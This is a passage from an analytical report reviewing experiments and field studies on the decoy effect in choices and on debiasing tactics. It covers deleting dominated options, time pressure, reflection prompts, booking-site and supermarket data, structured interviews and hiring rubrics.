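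With deletion, people also reject options instead of choosing one. In the select/reject effect described earlier, that change alone made people less favourable to an option with striking strengths and weaknesses. Deletion could have the same effect, and the decoy score would not reveal it, because a general shift towards one kind of ticket affects both versions of the plot equally.

Unlike a table of three jobs, the scatterplots contained clusters of decoys, which may have drawn the eye to that part of the plot. Deleting dots breaks up these clusters, which a table with a single decoy doesn't have. It is also uncertain how often decoys affect choices in plots of real data. Three earlier experiments in *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic, 2016) found the effect in two sets of scatterplots designed to produce it, but the result with real datasets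 was inconclusive.

### Judging candidates side by side or one at a time

Judging options separately has biases of its own, even if it avoids the decoy effect that can come from seeing them together. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012) studied how separate judgment affects gender bias in a simulated hiring decision. They asked 554 people to act as employers, who would earn a dollar for every problem their employee solved. The work was either adding numbers, which people associate with men, or finding words in a grid of letters, which people associate with women.

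Every employer learned each candidate's gender and first-round score, and knew that the average score was 10. Some employers saw one candidate, who had scored 9 or 10, and could either hire that person or take someone at random from the pool. Others saw a man and a woman side by side, one of whom had scored 9 and the other 10, and could hire either of them or take someone at random. In both tasks, the first-round score predicted later performance and gender did not.

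| Candidate for the number task | Hired when judged alone | Hired when judged beside the other |
|---|---|---|
| Man with a score of 9 | 65% | 3% |
| Woman with a score of 10 | 44% | 57% |

Across both tasks, 51% of employers who saw one below-average candidate hired that person, but only 8% hired the weaker of two candidates seen together. Part of this drop is automatic, because employers who saw two candidates had three options instead of two. But choosing at random would have lowered the rate only from 50% to 33%, a far smaller drop than the one observed.

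The evidence that employers paid more attention to scores is stronger than the evidence that they paid less attention to gender. When Bohnet and colleagues included both changes in the same statistical model, only the change in attention to scores was significant. They also never showed employers a man and a woman with the same score, which was the only relevant measure, so the experiment can't show whether employers would have used gender to break a tie.

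A side-by-side comparison helps when people find an attribute hard to judge on its own. Bohnet and colleagues cite an experiment by Hsee and others in which people who saw only one serving of ice cream would pay more for a small portion overflowing a tiny cup than for a large portion in a huge, half-empty one. People who saw both would pay more for the large portion. Those who saw only one could judge the fullness of the cup more easily than the amount of ice cream. Employers who saw one candidate at a time may have relied on a stereotype in the same way.

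The decoy effect arises from the same ease of comparison. In the hiring experiment, seeing that 10 beats 9 leads employers to the right answer, because only the score matters and no other candidates are named. In the job example, Job 2 is just as clearly better than Job 3(a), but that comparison leaves out Job 1. A comparison with a clear winner helps when it is between the options the chooser is really deciding between, but otherwise it can mislead.

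The hiring experiment also weakens the case for scoring each option alone against a fixed standard as a way to avoid decoys. Employers who judged only one candidate knew that the average score was 10, yet 65% still hired the man who scored 9. The printed benchmark apparently affected their choices less than a second candidate did. Employers were free to ignore the benchmark, so a rule that turned the score directly into a decision might have worked better.

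### Who decides that an option is dominated?

These results suggest a two-stage procedure. The chooser first removes every option that another option dominates, then compares the remaining options side by side, ignoring how many of the removed options each one dominated. No experiment here tested exactly this procedure, though the deletion study came closest.

The first stage does not require judgment if the attributes are already on record. A list of ten jobs contains 45 pairs, which a spreadsheet can check instantly. It is best if another person or a computer does this before the decider sees the list, because a decider who finds and deletes the decoy has already noticed that Job 2 beats it, and may remember that. A decider who never sees Job 3(a) has a list of two jobs and no decoy.

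However, dominance depends on which attributes count. Dimara and colleagues point out that a computer can hide inferior options only if it has all of the user's criteria. Job 3(a), for example, might be the only one within walking distance of home. A recruiter screening candidates for a manager could also remove a favourite's strong rival by leaving out the attribute on which the rival excels. The manager could check each removal if the recruiter had to name the better option and list the attributes compared.

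Measurement error can also make an option look dominated when it isn't. Job 2's rating for interest is only three points higher than Job 3(a)'s. If each rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of three points, and nothing else is known about the jobs, there is about a 24% chance that Job 3(a) is actually more interesting, so a small gap between subjective ratings is a weak reason to remove an option.

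Even a correct removal is safe only when the decider needs just one option. If a job seeker weights interest at 30% and promotion at 70%, using raw points, Job 2 scores 52.3, Job 3(a) scores 51.4 and Job 1 scores 48.7. If the employer then withdraws Job 2, the best job left is Job 3(a), the former decoy. An employer with two vacancies should put removed candidates back on the list after filling the first.

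### When no option is dominated

Removing dominated options would not remove a job that is much less interesting than Job 2 but one point better for promotion, because no job strictly dominates it. Few people would take that job, but it could still make Job 2 look good. People could extend the rule to "nearly" dominated options, but they would then have to decide how much interest one point of promotion is worth, which is the trade-off they were trying to avoid.

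The compromise effect poses a similar problem. The extreme option that makes another look moderate is a real candidate that some people will prefer. Dimara and colleagues note that highlighting the undominated options cannot prevent this effect or the influence of attractive options that turn out to be unavailable.

Pairwise comparison can also fail to produce a winner among undominated options. Suppose Job 4 scores 65 for interest and 52 for promotion prospects, and a job seeker follows a rule that seems sensible. She takes the more interesting of two jobs unless their interest scores are within ten points of each other, in which case she takes the one with better promotion prospects.

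| Comparison | Gap in interest | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Job 1 (83, 34) against Job 2 (74, 43) | 9 | Job 2 |
| Job 2 (74, 43) against Job 4 (65, 52) | 9 | Job 4 |
| Job 1 (83, 34) against Job 4 (65, 52) | 18 | Job 1 |

Each of the three jobs wins one comparison and loses one. In a knockout, the job left out of the first comparison always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result. Adding up each job's points with fixed weights and scales avoids this, because the totals rank the jobs consistently, though some may tie.

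## Laboratory experiments on delay and longer thinking

The people who deleted lottery tickets took about twice as long as those who clicked on one, so extra time may explain part of the effect of deletion. Experiments on time itself give conflicting results. When the question had a right answer and people could keep revising their choice for 20 seconds, the decoy effect rose quickly and then mostly faded. When people chose by taste and answered once, more time made the effect stronger. In reasoning tests, making people wait before they answered had no measurable effect.

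### Buying petrol against the clock

In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) gave people a budget to buy a fixed amount of petrol and let them keep what they did not spend. Each offer showed a quantity and a price, but not the price per litre, which alone determined the buyer's cost. The offers below are made up but follow the rules of the first experiment, in which people had to buy three litres.

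| Offer | Quantity | Price | Price per litre (not shown) | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 litres | €1.70 | €1.00 | Target |
| B | 2.5 litres | €2.38 | €0.95 | Competitor |
| C | 1.7 litres | €2.04 | €1.20 | Decoy |

A is clearly better than C because it offers the same quantity at a lower price, but comparing A with B requires division. Someone who chooses A because it is better than C spends about 14 cents more than necessary on three litres. Here the experimenter can tell whether choosing the target is a mistake, which nobody can do in the job example. Across all the screens, the competitor's price per litre ranged symmetrically from 15% below the target's to 15% above it, so lower prices can't explain an overall preference for the target.

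Each screen stayed open for 20 seconds. People could click on an offer at any point and change their minds as often as they liked. The computer then drew one of the 20 seconds at random, and the offer selected at that second counted. Anyone who had not yet clicked got a random offer, which could be the decoy. People therefore had a reason to click early and to switch when they found something better, so the clicks show which offer each person thought best at each moment.

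| | First experiment, quantities as pictures | First experiment, quantities as numbers | Second experiment, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 63 | 48 | 198 |
| Average time of first click | 4.3 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Average time of second click | 9.4 seconds | 8.8 seconds | 9.4 seconds |
| Screens with only one click | 28% | 31% | 49% |
| Decoy effect after 20 seconds | Near zero | Near zero | About a third of its peak |

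In the first experiment, the target's lead over the competitor peaked at about 25 percentage points in the early seconds and had almost disappeared by the end. The second experiment had hardly any students, and its participants were older and slightly less educated than those in the first. Their decoy effect also rose and fell, but it was still significantly above zero when time ran out.

*Fast then Slow* (Gaudeul and Crosetto, 2019), an earlier analysis of the first experiment, expressed the bias as a price difference. After four seconds, people favoured the target as much as if the competitor had cost 24% more than it did. The figure fell to 6% after eight seconds, 4% after 12, 2% after 16 and 1% after 20. The last two estimates are compatible with no bias.

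The bias lasted longer when the target and competitor cost the same per litre, and was still worth 8% of the price at the end (95% interval 5% to 11%). On those screens the target cost no more than the competitor, so a careful buyer had no reason to switch. Most decoy experiments try to make people indifferent between the two main options, and here extra time reduced the bias least under that condition. In the second experiment, however, the bias shrank on the equal-price screens as well.

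### What revising a choice contributed

The 2019 analysis also tracked where people went after their first click on screens with a decoy.

| First choice | Share of first choices | Switched to target | Switched to competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |
| Competitor | 37.0% | 27.6% | – |
| Decoy | 7.0% | 63.4% | 23.1% |

These rates imply that the target led by 18 points after the first click and by about 2 points after the second. On similar screens where the third offer was poor but not obviously dominated, people left the two main offers at almost equal rates, 26.9% and 28.2%. With a decoy present, they were more likely to leave the target.

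The target's lead would have fallen somewhat even if people had switched at random. More people had chosen the target to begin with, so if 28% of each group had switched, its lead would still have dropped to about 11 points. A shrinking decoy effect is therefore weak evidence of better thinking on its own. Gaudeul and Crosetto also found that choices followed the price per litre more closely as time passed. This is stronger evidence, because random switching would not produce it.

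The decline came partly from people revising their choices and partly from people who waited before their first click. These slower choosers were less drawn to the target, so the average fell as they began to choose. The 2019 analysis estimated that 61% of participants began with a shortcut and then moved to comparing prices, 18% compared prices from the start, and 21% avoided the decoy but became no more accurate with time.

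Gaudeul and Crosetto explain the revisions with a model in which the first choice is a race among three offers and the second is a race between the winner and the runner-up. The decoy has usually dropped out by then, so it no longer influences the choice. This resembles the two-stage procedure from the deletion experiments, except that people carry it out in their heads. The model reproduces the rise and fall of the decoy's effect but predicts a smaller effect than observed. It also assumes that people narrow the list to two, which the clicks cannot confirm.

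The payment rule may also have exaggerated the early peak. A buyer who needs time to work out prices does well to click on A at once, before calculating, simply to avoid being stuck with C. The early click therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the buyer thinks A is best. Gaudeul and Crosetto acknowledge this problem but consider it minor, since shoppers who are short of time can reason in the same way. It matters more for measuring what a delay adds. The proper comparison for that is with people who choose at their own pace and stop when they are ready, and neither experiment had such a group.

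### Weaker effects when people hurry

Pettibone (2012), in *Testing the effect of time pressure on asymmetric dominance and compromise decoys*, found that time pressure weakened the decoy effect, although it ought to strengthen the effect if the effect is a shortcut. Students chose among three products of the same kind, such as computers, lawnmowers or plane tickets, each described by two attributes. The figures stayed on the screen for two, four, six or eight seconds. After they vanished, the students had to choose as fast as possible, which took them about a second.

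Among the 79 students whose lists contained a decoy, the target got 56% of choices overall and the competitor 31%. The target's lead was significant at four, six and eight seconds but not at two. It grew by about five points for each extra second. The lead at six seconds was below this trend, which is unsurprising with only about 20 students at each time limit.

Another possible explanation is that hurried students were guessing. They picked the decoy 19% of the time at two seconds and 6% at eight. If people choose a decoy only when they guess, and guess evenly among the three products, then 57% of the two-second choices were guesses, compared with 18% of the eight-second ones. That would reduce the decoy effect at two seconds to roughly half its eight-second level. The fitted trend implies a bigger drop, to about a quarter of that level, so guessing probably explains only part of the result.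 Pettibone tried a similar correction and still found that the target's advantage grew with time, but had to exclude about a quarter of the students to calculate it.

Gaudeul and Crosetto cite two other studies with similar results. In a 2014 experiment by Trueblood and others, the decoy effect grew as the time limit rose from one second to two and then to five. In later work by Cataldo and Cohen, the decoy effect was smaller in people's quicker decisions than in their slower ones. However, people in the second study set their own pace and may have slowed down on the lists they found hard, which are also the lists where a decoy can have the most influence.

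Dhar, Nowlis and Sherman (2000), in *Trying hard or hardly trying*, are often cited on this question, but they measured the compromise effect and the appeal of an option that is average on everything. They reasoned that time pressure should make these effects larger if people fall for them to save effort, but smaller if the effects come from paying close attention to how the options relate. Both effects shrank under time pressure. According to Pettibone, the hurried group had 15 seconds, which is longer than people usually need for a list of three, so it is unclear how rushed they were.

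The compromise effect is a poor guide to the decoy effect. In Pettibone's experiment it took longer to appear than the decoy effect and reached significance only at six seconds. In the petrol task it reversed, and people favoured the extreme offer, possibly because a tiny quantity or a tiny price makes the division easier.

### Why the results differ

The length of the time limits explains some of the disagreement. An experiment that stops at eight seconds can record the rise of the decoy effect and miss a later fall. All the experiments are consistent with an early rise, because people need a moment to notice that one option dominates another. But the effect among Pettibone's students was strongest at eight seconds, when the bias in the petrol task had already mostly disappeared. The petrol buyers could look at the offers for two seconds before the 20 seconds began, so they had been looking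 for ten seconds by that point, which explains a little of the mismatch.

A more important difference is what people could do with the time. A petrol buyer who keeps working can discover that B costs 95 cents a litre and A costs a euro, which settles the choice. A student choosing between a faster laptop and one with a longer battery life can't settle it by calculation. Further thought may just bring the student back to the one comparison with a clear answer, the target against the decoy, as the sequential-comparison account predicts. The results from the equal-price screens in the first petrol experiment also fit this explanation, because the calculation there gave buyers no reason to abandon the target.

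The petrol buyers could also change their answer while the offers were still in front of them, and they earned more if they got it right, whereas Pettibone's students answered once, from memory, for course credit. The petrol buyers also couldn't save time by stopping early, because the screen stayed up for 20 seconds regardless. In ordinary decoy experiments, people can move on as soon as they have an answer they like, and most show the effect even though nobody is rushing them.

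No experiment has separated these differences. One could do so by recording provisional choices between laptops or jobs over 20 seconds, and asking another group for a single final choice of petrol after the same time. Gaudeul and Crosetto say it is an open question whether their result would carry over to choices that depend on taste.

### Waiting compared with other ways to prompt thought

None of these experiments made people wait before deciding, which is what most people mean when they recommend sleeping on a decision. Gaudeul and Crosetto noted in 2023 that nobody had yet tested enforced waiting on context effects. The best evidence on waiting comes from reasoning problems.

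In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) compared methods of getting people to think harder. They tested 3,667 adults in the UK, about 200 for each method. Everyone answered five questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5.

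| Method | Average score out of 5 | Typical time per question | Gain over the control groups, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control groups) | 2.24 | 18 seconds | – |
| Forced 10-second wait | 2.22 | 20 seconds | −0.01 |
| Forced 20-second wait | 2.29 | 28 seconds | 0.02 |
| Instruction to rely on reason | 2.26 | 21 seconds | 0.01 |
| 20 pence per correct answer | 2.53 | 21 seconds | 0.18 |
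| Written justification | 2.55 | 78 seconds | 0.19 |
| Short debiasing training | 2.75 | 23 seconds | 0.31 |
| Long debiasing training | 3.17 | 25 seconds | 0.58 |

The 10-second wait was a weak test of delay, because people already took about 18 seconds without it. The 20-second wait, with an on-screen reminder to consider their answer carefully, made people spend roughly ten more seconds on each question but had no detectable effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.15 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.19, so a benefit as large as that of the short training is very unlikely.

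In the short training, people tried three questions that illustrate common errors and then saw the right answers. They then spent only five seconds more per question than the control groups and scored half a point higher. The long version added explanations and asked people to write down what they had learned, which took about five extra minutes before the test. Both versions showed people errors to look for. Part of the gain may come from practice, however, since the training questions were trick questions like those in the test. None of the questions in the training or the test involved a decoy.

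An earlier experiment with 1,748 people produced the same ranking (Isler, Yilmaz and Dogruyol, 2020, *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*). It used questions that reward careful reading, such as what place you are in after passing the runner in second place. People who justified their answers scored 0.47 standard deviations higher than people who had no extra task, and those who had debiasing training scored 0.52 higher. Asking people to think for 20 seconds had no significant effect.

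That wait was voluntary, and people skipped it on about a third of the questions. Those who always waited scored 2.70 out of 4, and the others scored 2.02. This difference doesn't show that waiting helped, because careful people are more likely both to follow instructions and to answer correctly. The later experiment avoided this problem by making the wait compulsory, and it found no benefit.

Isler and Yilmaz also had some people answer within five seconds and then reconsider for at least ten. Their average score rose from about 1.65 to 2.12, but the control groups, who were neither rushed nor asked to reconsider, scored 2.24. Reconsidering recovered most of what the rushed group had lost by answering quickly. Comparing a rushed answer with a later one therefore makes delay look more useful than it is. The same caution applies to the petrol experiments, where the payment rule encouraged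 a quick first click.

The benefit of written justification is harder to extend to decoys. Someone who tries to explain why the ball costs 10 pence may notice that the bat would then cost £1.10 on its own, but someone who writes "Job 2 is better than Job 3(a)" will find nothing wrong with the sentence. The gain also differed between the two experiments (0.47 and 0.19 standard deviations), and Isler and Yilmaz list other studies in which justification had no effect or made decisions worse.

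Delay can also work by letting a feeling pass. Isler and Yilmaz mention an experiment in which a 15-minute break made people less likely to reject an offer in a bargaining game, possibly because their anger had cooled. Gaudeul and Crosetto cite studies in which waiting periods led people to make more patient choices and choose healthier food. A cooling-off period makes sense where the error comes from anger or appetite. It offers less against a decoy in a table of job scores, because that error doesn't come from a passing feeling and the table will look the same the next day.

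### Telling doctors to slow down

Medical diagnosis is a useful test outside the psychology laboratory because the work has right answers and the people doing it are trained. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes three trials of the advice to slow down. In one, researchers encouraged residents, who are doctors in specialist training, to take their time, and the residents spent longer on the cases but were no more accurate. In another, emergency physicians and residents did no better when they worked slowly and without interruptions. In the third, a randomised trial, trainees and senior staff worked through written cases designed to trigger biases, and a slow-down strategy did not improve their diagnoses.

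The third trial is closest to the decoy problem because its cases contained a deliberate trap. The review does not report how large a benefit the trials could have missed, so they are better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. The trials also show that delay does not always help, even when there is a right answer. The petrol buyers knew how to check an offer and needed only the time to do it. Extra time is less useful to a doctor who has never learned to recognise a rare disease and so has nothing to check the notes against, and a doctor who knows the disease may think of it straight away without needing more time.

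### What to do with the extra time

Delay should help most when the chooser has a standard and uses the time to apply it. A job seeker who has already decided how to rate jobs and how much each criterion counts needs about a minute to work out each job's total. A deadline too short for this makes the choice worse, while waiting a week after working out the totals doesn't improve it. If the job seeker hasn't made those decisions, a week's wait could make the choice better or worse.

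Without using any weights, the job seeker can cover up Job 3(a) and check whether Job 2 still looks better than Job 1. This shows whether the preference depends on the decoy, but not which job is better. Like the regret prompt, this check has people question their choice, but it is more specific about what to question.

A test of this idea would need one group that chooses freely, one that makes the check, and one that waits for as long as the check takes. If the decoy effect shrank as much in the waiting group as in the checking group, the benefit would come from time alone. The results on reasoning problems suggest that time alone would not produce the full benefit.

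## Field studies in markets and organisations

In most experiments so far, people chose from a short list of options described by two numbers, with little at stake. Shoppers and employers rarely choose this way. Researchers who used pictures or real products instead of numbers, or who studied real customers, have usually found a small decoy effect or none, so there may be little of this bias to remove from ordinary shopping. Field studies of debiasing tactics deal with other problems, such as predicting who will do a job well and paying people fairly for the same performance.

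### Numbers, pictures and diluted drinks

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found no decoy effect in any of 19 studies with 68 to 681 participants each. In these studies, people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number. In one, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted a half-strength grape version as a decoy. A decoy effect would have raised the normal grape drink's share, but its share was 53% without the decoy and 39% with it (p = .06).

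Frederick and colleagues then changed only how they showed one attribute of the options. They showed the chance of winning a gamble as either a percentage or the shaded part of a wheel, and a television's picture quality as either a rating or a photograph.

| Options | People | Target's share with numbers, without and with decoy | Target's share with pictures, without and with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
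| Gambles, larger prizes | 507 | 14%, 28% | 24%, 26% |
| Gambles, smaller prizes | 791 | 21%, 37% | 34%, 35% |
| Televisions | 240 | 33%, 57% | 53%, 35% |

Assuming equal group sizes, the decoy's effect in the two gamble studies combined was about 14 points larger with numbers than with wheels (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 23). The fall in the television study was not significant (p = .07), and it did not recur when Frederick and colleagues asked 4,033 web users the question. The decoy again helped the target when quality was shown as a number and had no detectable effect when it was shown as a photograph.

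Asking people to put a number on what they saw before choosing did not reliably restore the decoy effect. In one study, 511 people saw the wheels, and half estimated the probabilities before choosing. The decoy had no effect in either half. In a similar television study with 1,945 people, rating the photographs first did produce a small effect, from 34% to 41%.

Yang and Lynn tested 91 more choices in 2014. They found a significant decoy effect in 24% of the choices that used only numbers and in 4% of those that used pictures or verbal descriptions, according to *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024). The 4% is about two choices out of 54, hardly more than chance would produce. The 24% is well above chance, but most numerical decoys still had no significant effect.

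### The reply from the effect's discoverers

Huber, Payne and Puto, who first demonstrated the attraction effect in 1982, answered in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014). According to Trendl's summary in *Essays on context effects in behavioural economics* (2019), they argued that five conditions can suppress the effect and that many of the failed studies contained at least one of them.

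Someone who strongly prefers cherry will not switch to grape because a worse grape drink is added as a decoy to make the first grape drink look better. If half the tasters love cherry and half love grape, the average looks evenly balanced although hardly anyone is undecided. People may also fail to notice that the decoy is worse, or they may notice and find the watery drink so unpleasant that it puts them off grape altogether. If the decoy is too attractive, people may choose it instead.

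These are reasonable objections to the claim that decoys work only with numbers, but they give less support to the view that decoys matter in shops. Shoppers often have firm preferences and often don't notice that one product dominates another. If the effect requires undecided people and an obvious comparison, it will be uncommon where those conditions are rare.

Brendl and colleagues proposed a different boundary, between magnitudes and qualities. Using pictures, they found decoy effects when the attributes were magnitudes, such as the size of a bottle, and repulsion when they were qualities, such as colour. In one experiment, people imagined choosing a seat for a debate with a speaker at each side of the stage. Moving an inferior seat from the left side to the right raised the share choosing the better right-hand seat from 39.8% to 58.4%. The distinction explains the soft drink results,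 because flavour is a quality, but not the gamble results, because the shaded part of a wheel is a magnitude.

### Choosing between films

*A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* (Trendl, Stewart and Mullett, 2020) reports two experiments designed to meet the conditions in the reply. Online volunteers saw posters of well-known films and said which film they preferred. They did not buy tickets or watch the films, so the experiments tested realistic options but not real purchases.

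In the first experiment, 322 people rated 200 films from 1 to 7. Trendl used each person's ratings to build lists of three films, each with a target, a competitor and a decoy. The target and competitor had the same rating, and the decoy's was at least three points lower. Trendl used an analysis of plot descriptions and genres to pick a decoy that resembled the target. The participants who qualified returned about three days later to choose from the lists. Among the 101 in the analysis, the target's average share was 50%, with an interval from 49% to 52%.

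That is a precise null result, but many of the films meant to be similar did not seem similar to participants. Trendl therefore ran a second experiment with 400 films, more detailed genre labels and similarity ratings from a separate group. This time people saw the decoy as more like the target, but there was still no decoy effect.

The design has another weakness that better matching could not fix. Because the target and competitor had equal ratings, a decoy rated three points below one was also three points below the other. A disliked film is therefore clearly worse than both of its rivals, whereas Job 3(a) in the job example is clearly worse than Job 2 but hard to compare with Job 1. On the win-counting account described earlier, a decoy that is worse than both rivals gives the target no advantage. The result is therefore strong evidence about films people already have opinions on, but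 weaker evidence about options that involve a real trade-off.

### Flights on a booking site

The first field test of the decoy effect with real customers took place in a grocery store. Doyle and others (1999) added baked beans that were clearly worse than a product already on the shelf, either a more expensive brand of the same quality or cheap beans in damaged cans, and reported a sizeable effect. Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022), in *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*, knew of only one other field test, on hand-washing in a food factory, which the journal had retracted because of anomalies in the data.

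Rafai and colleagues ran a far larger test on a site that compares flights. The site recommends the cheapest flight and the fastest above its list of results. It also recommended a third flight to randomly selected users, dominated by one of those two. For example, if the cheapest flight costs $300 and takes 14 hours and the fastest costs $500 and takes 8, a $350 flight that takes 15 hours is a decoy for the cheapest.

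The analysis covers 146,851 searches by 44,255 users, each of which returned at least one possible decoy. About 17% of users selected a flight, whether or not the site recommended a decoy. The two groups differed by a third of a percentage point (p = .33), and the article's text and tables are inconsistent about which was higher. About 5% in each group selected one of the two original recommendations.

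The closest equivalent to a laboratory test used searches where decoys for both flights were available and the site picked one at random. About 2% of users selected the target and about 2% the competitor. Judging from the reported test, the target's share of these selections was between about 45% and 55%, so the decoy could have had an effect of a few percentage points, but not a large one.

The reported Bayes factors favour "no effect" by about 40 to 1 or more, but they are mostly evidence against a large decoy effect. The calculation compared no effect with a range of effects that included very large ones, and a hypothesis that predicts large effects fits the data poorly whenever the true effect is small.

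The test was also milder than adding a new product, because the decoy was already in the list, which averaged about 38 flights, and the site only moved it into view. Flights also differed in departure time and airline, so one that was worse on price and duration might still suit someone better. Rafai and colleagues measured clicks through to a seller rather than bookings. They found no clear effect in shorter lists or among flights with similar prices. Among their main subgroups, only searches made more than four weeks before departure showed a significant effect in the expected direction, and they declined to interpret it because they had made so many comparisons.

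This failure is more likely to come from the number of other things a traveller can look at, including other websites, than from pictures replacing figures. Price and duration are numbers, and almost everybody prefers less of each.

### Subscriptions on a fan site

Kato and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. A typical artist might offer one plan at 300 yen and a better one at 500. The decoy is a third plan that costs 1,000 yen and gives the same rewards as the 500-yen plan.

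Kato and colleagues could not add decoy plans themselves, so they emailed 7,584 randomly chosen artists to suggest adding one and did not email another 994. After dropping artists without sales before or after the emails, they analysed 3,952. Only 4.4% of the emailed artists added a decoy plan, compared with 0.9% of the others. To estimate the effect of adding a plan, they divided the difference in sales between the two groups by the difference in take-up, a standard method for experiments where few people follow the suggestion. This attributes the whole difference in sales to the few artists who added a plan because of the email.

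Across all artists, the increase in sales was not quite significant (p = .054). It was significant for artists in the middle half by previous sales (p = .005), and there was no sign of it in the top or bottom quarter. Kato and colleagues describe the middle-half result as a 5.7% increase, but the estimate is 5.75 on a logarithmic scale. Taken literally, that means a decoy plan multiplied sales by about 300.

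A decoy alone could not do that, so something else must have contributed. The estimate for all artists implies that average log sales were about 0.19 higher in the emailed group, or roughly 20%, although more than 95% of that group added nothing. The groups may have differed by chance. The email may also have led artists to improve their existing plans or post more work, and the method wrongly counts any such effect as the decoy's.

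The sales pattern is also unlike a decoy effect. A decoy should move subscribers from the 300-yen plan to the 500-yen one and raise the average payment. In the experiment, the gain came from more subscribers, not from higher payments per subscriber. A separate analysis of new subscribers, restricted to the two original plans, found a rise in the average payment for the middle half of artists (p = .049), but not for artists overall. Fans who want to support an artist also may not see the 1,000-yen plan as inferior, because a higher payment gives the artist more support.

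### Three months of supermarket wine

In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) looked for the decoy effect in existing records of 3.6 million purchases by about 755,000 loyalty-card holders at a British supermarket chain. They took prices from the till and quality ratings from Vivino, a wine-review app. They picked 20 pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other better rated, and compared stores and days on which the rest of the selection made one or the other look good by comparison.

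When the cheaper wine beat the average of the other wines on both price and rating, its share against its rival rose by about two percentage points. When the better-rated wine did so, its share rose by about one point. The effect was much smaller among people who often bought wine than among those who rarely did.

The dataset is too large for chance to be a serious explanation, but nobody assigned the selections at random. Stores stock what their customers buy, so customers who faced different selections may also have had different tastes. Controlling for the size and average quality of the selection only partly deals with this. Devine and colleagues also had to infer what was on the shelf from what sold that day, so their data would omit a perfect decoy, which nobody ever buys.

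The role of experience is plausible because it also fits the laboratory setting, where participants have no history with Job 1 or Job 2 and can rely only on the table, whereas a regular wine buyer remembers the last bottle. Kato and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared new subscribers to artists who had added a decoy plan on their own initiative with new subscribers to artists who had not. In their model, the decoy multiplied the odds of choosing the target by 1.71 for users with no subscriptions that month, but by only about 1.17 for users with one.

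| Study | Data | Random assignment | Estimated decoy effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafai and colleagues | 146,851 flight searches | Yes | None detected; target's share about 45% to 55% |
| Kato and colleagues | 3,952 artists | Emails only | Higher sales in the middle half, but implausibly large |
| Devine and colleagues | 3.6 million wine purchases | No | About 1 to 2 points |

An effect this small can still matter to a seller. Devine and colleagues put the possible gain at about £19,000 over three months for the selections they studied. The effect matters much less to a shopper. A tactic that removed it would be hard to test, because a study would need about 39,000 choices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the target's share from 51% to 50%. None of the three studies tested such a tactic.

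### Structured interviews

Employers have tested criteria set in advance far more than any other tactic in this report, mainly in job interviews. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a common scale. An unstructured interview leaves the questions to the interviewer, who forms an overall impression.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, estimated the correlation between interview scores and later job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. These correlations imply that an employer who picks the higher-scoring of two random applicants will get the better performer about 64% of the time with a structured interview and 56% with an unstructured one, compared with 50% by chance.

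Older reviews report higher correlations between interview ratings and job performance. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 estimates, which many textbooks still repeat, were 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Raw correlations are too low because employers see the performance of only the people they hire, so researchers adjust them upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier adjustments were often too large. Their revision lowered both estimates but widened the gap between them. Results also vary widely between employers, and most of the true correlations for structured interviews lie between about 0.2 and 0.65.

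Interviews that predict performance better are not necessarily less biased. These studies usually measure performance by a supervisor's rating, which interviewers could predict well partly because they share the supervisor's prejudices. Differences in interview scores between groups are more direct evidence. In a meta-analysis of 31 studies, Huffcutt and Roth (1998) found that Black applicants scored 0.32 standard deviations below white applicants in interviews with little structure and 0.23 below in highly structured ones. The gap was modestly smaller in the highly structured interviews, as hoped, but the comparison is between different interviews with different applicants. A gap in scores can also reflect unequal schooling or experience as well as an interviewer's bias.

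McCarthy, Van Iddekinge and Campion (2010) tested whether interviewers favour people like themselves, a likely source of bias. In highly structured interviews with nearly 20,000 applicants for a managerial job, scores did not depend on whether interviewer and applicant shared a race or gender. The study had no unstructured interviews for comparison, so it cannot show that structure was the reason.

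Structured interviews change the questions, the scoring and often the interviewers' training, so studies of them cannot isolate the effect of the scoring sheet. These studies also do not measure decoy effects. They do show that scoring people separately on fixed criteria can improve real decisions. A decoy experiment that measures how often people choose the target option cannot show this when the choice is a matter of taste.

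### Rubrics in university hiring

Many American universities now require hiring committees to score applicants on a rubric. There is little research on whether this reduces bias. In *Do Rubrics Live up to Their Promise?*, Culpepper, White-Lewis and colleagues (2023) point out that the studies with favourable results looked at rubrics that departments had adopted together with other measures to make hiring fairer.

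Blair-Loy and others (2022) studied an engineering department that hired more women after it began using rubrics. Scores for research productivity and impact still showed gender bias, but women made up for it with higher average scores for contributions to diversity. Hiring may therefore have changed because the department added a criterion on which women did well, while the existing criteria remained biased.

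Changing one feature of a rubric at a time shows more clearly which features affect bias. Rivera and Tilcsik (2019) compared scales for rating university teachers and found that ratings of men and women were closer on a six-point scale than on a ten-point one. They suggested that a perfect ten calls up stereotypes of brilliance. If so, the number of points on a scale, which few committees would think to discuss, can add or remove bias.

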